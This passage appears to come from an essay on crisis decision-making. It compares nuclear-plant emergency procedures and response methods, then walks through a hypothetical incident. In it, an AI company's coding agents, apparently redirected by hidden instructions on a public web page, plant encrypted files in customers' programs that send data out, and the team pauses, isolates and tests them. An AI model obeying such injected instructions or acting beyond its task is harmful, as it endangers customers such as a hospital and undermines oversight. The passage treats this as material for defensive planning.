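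The procedures did not cover everything. In one emergency, crews had to find a leak into a neighbouring cooling system without explicit instructions. In a variant, a procedure for that leak existed, but the steps crews followed did not always lead them to it. In another emergency, crews restored a lost water supply and then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut off the water again. Most crews saw the problem and skipped those steps.

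Some crews relied on the procedures too much. In one case the instructions allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions got worse, but most didn't realise this and waited until they reached a clearer instruction. In each emergency at least one crew, or about 10 percent, had trouble finding the cause and responding properly.

Roth and colleagues concluded that operators still need to form their own picture of events. This only partly supports Klein. The procedures left the crews much less to work out for themselves, and the crews knew the plant well enough to fill the gaps. People facing a new type of AI crisis will have less knowledge to draw on, which is a reason to keep the first instructions few, broad and easy to reverse.

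### Choosing a method for the time available

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What takes the place of recognition | Evidence | Time during the crisis | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom-based procedure | Limits on vital functions | Long use in nuclear plants, little for AI | Minutes | Gaps or outdated steps |
| Commitment in advance | A choice made in calm conditions | A few mixed cases | Almost none | People abandon it when it is costly |
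| Small reversible test | New feedback | Sound principle, few direct studies | Minutes to days | Misses dangers that need full scale |
| Premortem | Imagined failures | A few small experiments | 10 to 45 minutes | Renews confidence in a bad plan |
| Structured judgment | Separate scores | Good for hiring, weak for crises | One to three hours | Omits the decisive question |
| Structured analogies | Several partly similar cases | Promising for conflicts | About an hour | No case is close enough |
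| Newcomer or rival team | A fresh reading of the evidence | Simulators and field reports | 30 minutes to several hours | Adopts the first team's view |
| Simple rule | One sign and a cut-off | Strong in some fields | Seconds | Doesn't suit the situation |

### One emergency at two speeds

Suppose an AI company's agents write software for 3,000 customers, including a hospital. At 2 a.m. a monitor finds that the agents have begun adding the same small encrypted file to customers' programs. Nobody asked for it. The cause could be a faulty update, an outsider or the agents themselves.

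If the files are doing nothing, delay does little harm, so under the break-even rule the team can take six hours. The team allows itself only thirty minutes in the version of the emergency where the files have begun sending data to an unknown address.

| Step | Thirty-minute version | Six-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Check the vital functions | Minutes 0–5 | First 15 minutes |
| Write down separate explanations and predictions | Minutes 5–8 | Next 15 minutes |
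| Contain the agents | Premortem in minutes 8–12, trial pause until minute 17, then a full pause | Within an hour, a person must approve every change the agents make |
| Bring in other people | Minutes 17–30: warn customers and wake a second team | Hours 1–2: a second team reads the records before hearing the first team's view |
| Look for similar cases | Skip | Hour 2: list several, and note how each differs |
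| Test explanations | Skip | Hours 2–4: run copies of the agents in isolation |
| Decide | Keep the pause unless someone has shown that the files are harmless | Hours 5–6: score the main questions separately, discuss them, then hold a premortem |

In the thirty-minute version, an analyst feels uneasy about a full pause but can't say why. During the premortem, the analyst suggests that the files might do something worse if they lose contact with the agents, so the team first pauses only the agents on the company's own computers and watches for five minutes. Nothing happens. This is only weak reassurance, but data are still leaving customers' systems, so the team decides to pause the rest. It calls the hospital so that staff there can switch to their backup, then pauses every agent and blocks the address. At minute 30 nobody knows what the files are for, so the pause continues.

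In the six-hour version, an experienced engineer is sure the files come from a faulty update, like a bug the company fixed in the spring. If so, the previous version of the agents should not produce them. The team runs both versions in isolation, and both produce the files. When the team asks how the spring bug differed, the engineer admits it never produced encrypted files.

The second team notices in the records that every affected agent had read the same public web page, which may contain hidden instructions. The researchers block the page and run 300 more tests, and no file appears. That puts the failure rate under these conditions below about 1 percent but, as someone points out in the premortem, doesn't rule out a second page with similar instructions. The team decides to let the agents work without individual approval for 30 customers who agree to a trial. It writes down in advance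 that a single new file will end the trial.

The company would need to rehearse both versions in exercises, because a tired team is unlikely to learn the steps at 2 a.m. The team would still get many of its ideas from intuition. The engineer's confident hunch was wrong, but it gave the team an explanation to test. The analyst's vague hunch led the team to try the pause on a small scale first. Under the procedure, a hunch could add an option or a warning, but it was not enough to let the agents resume work.
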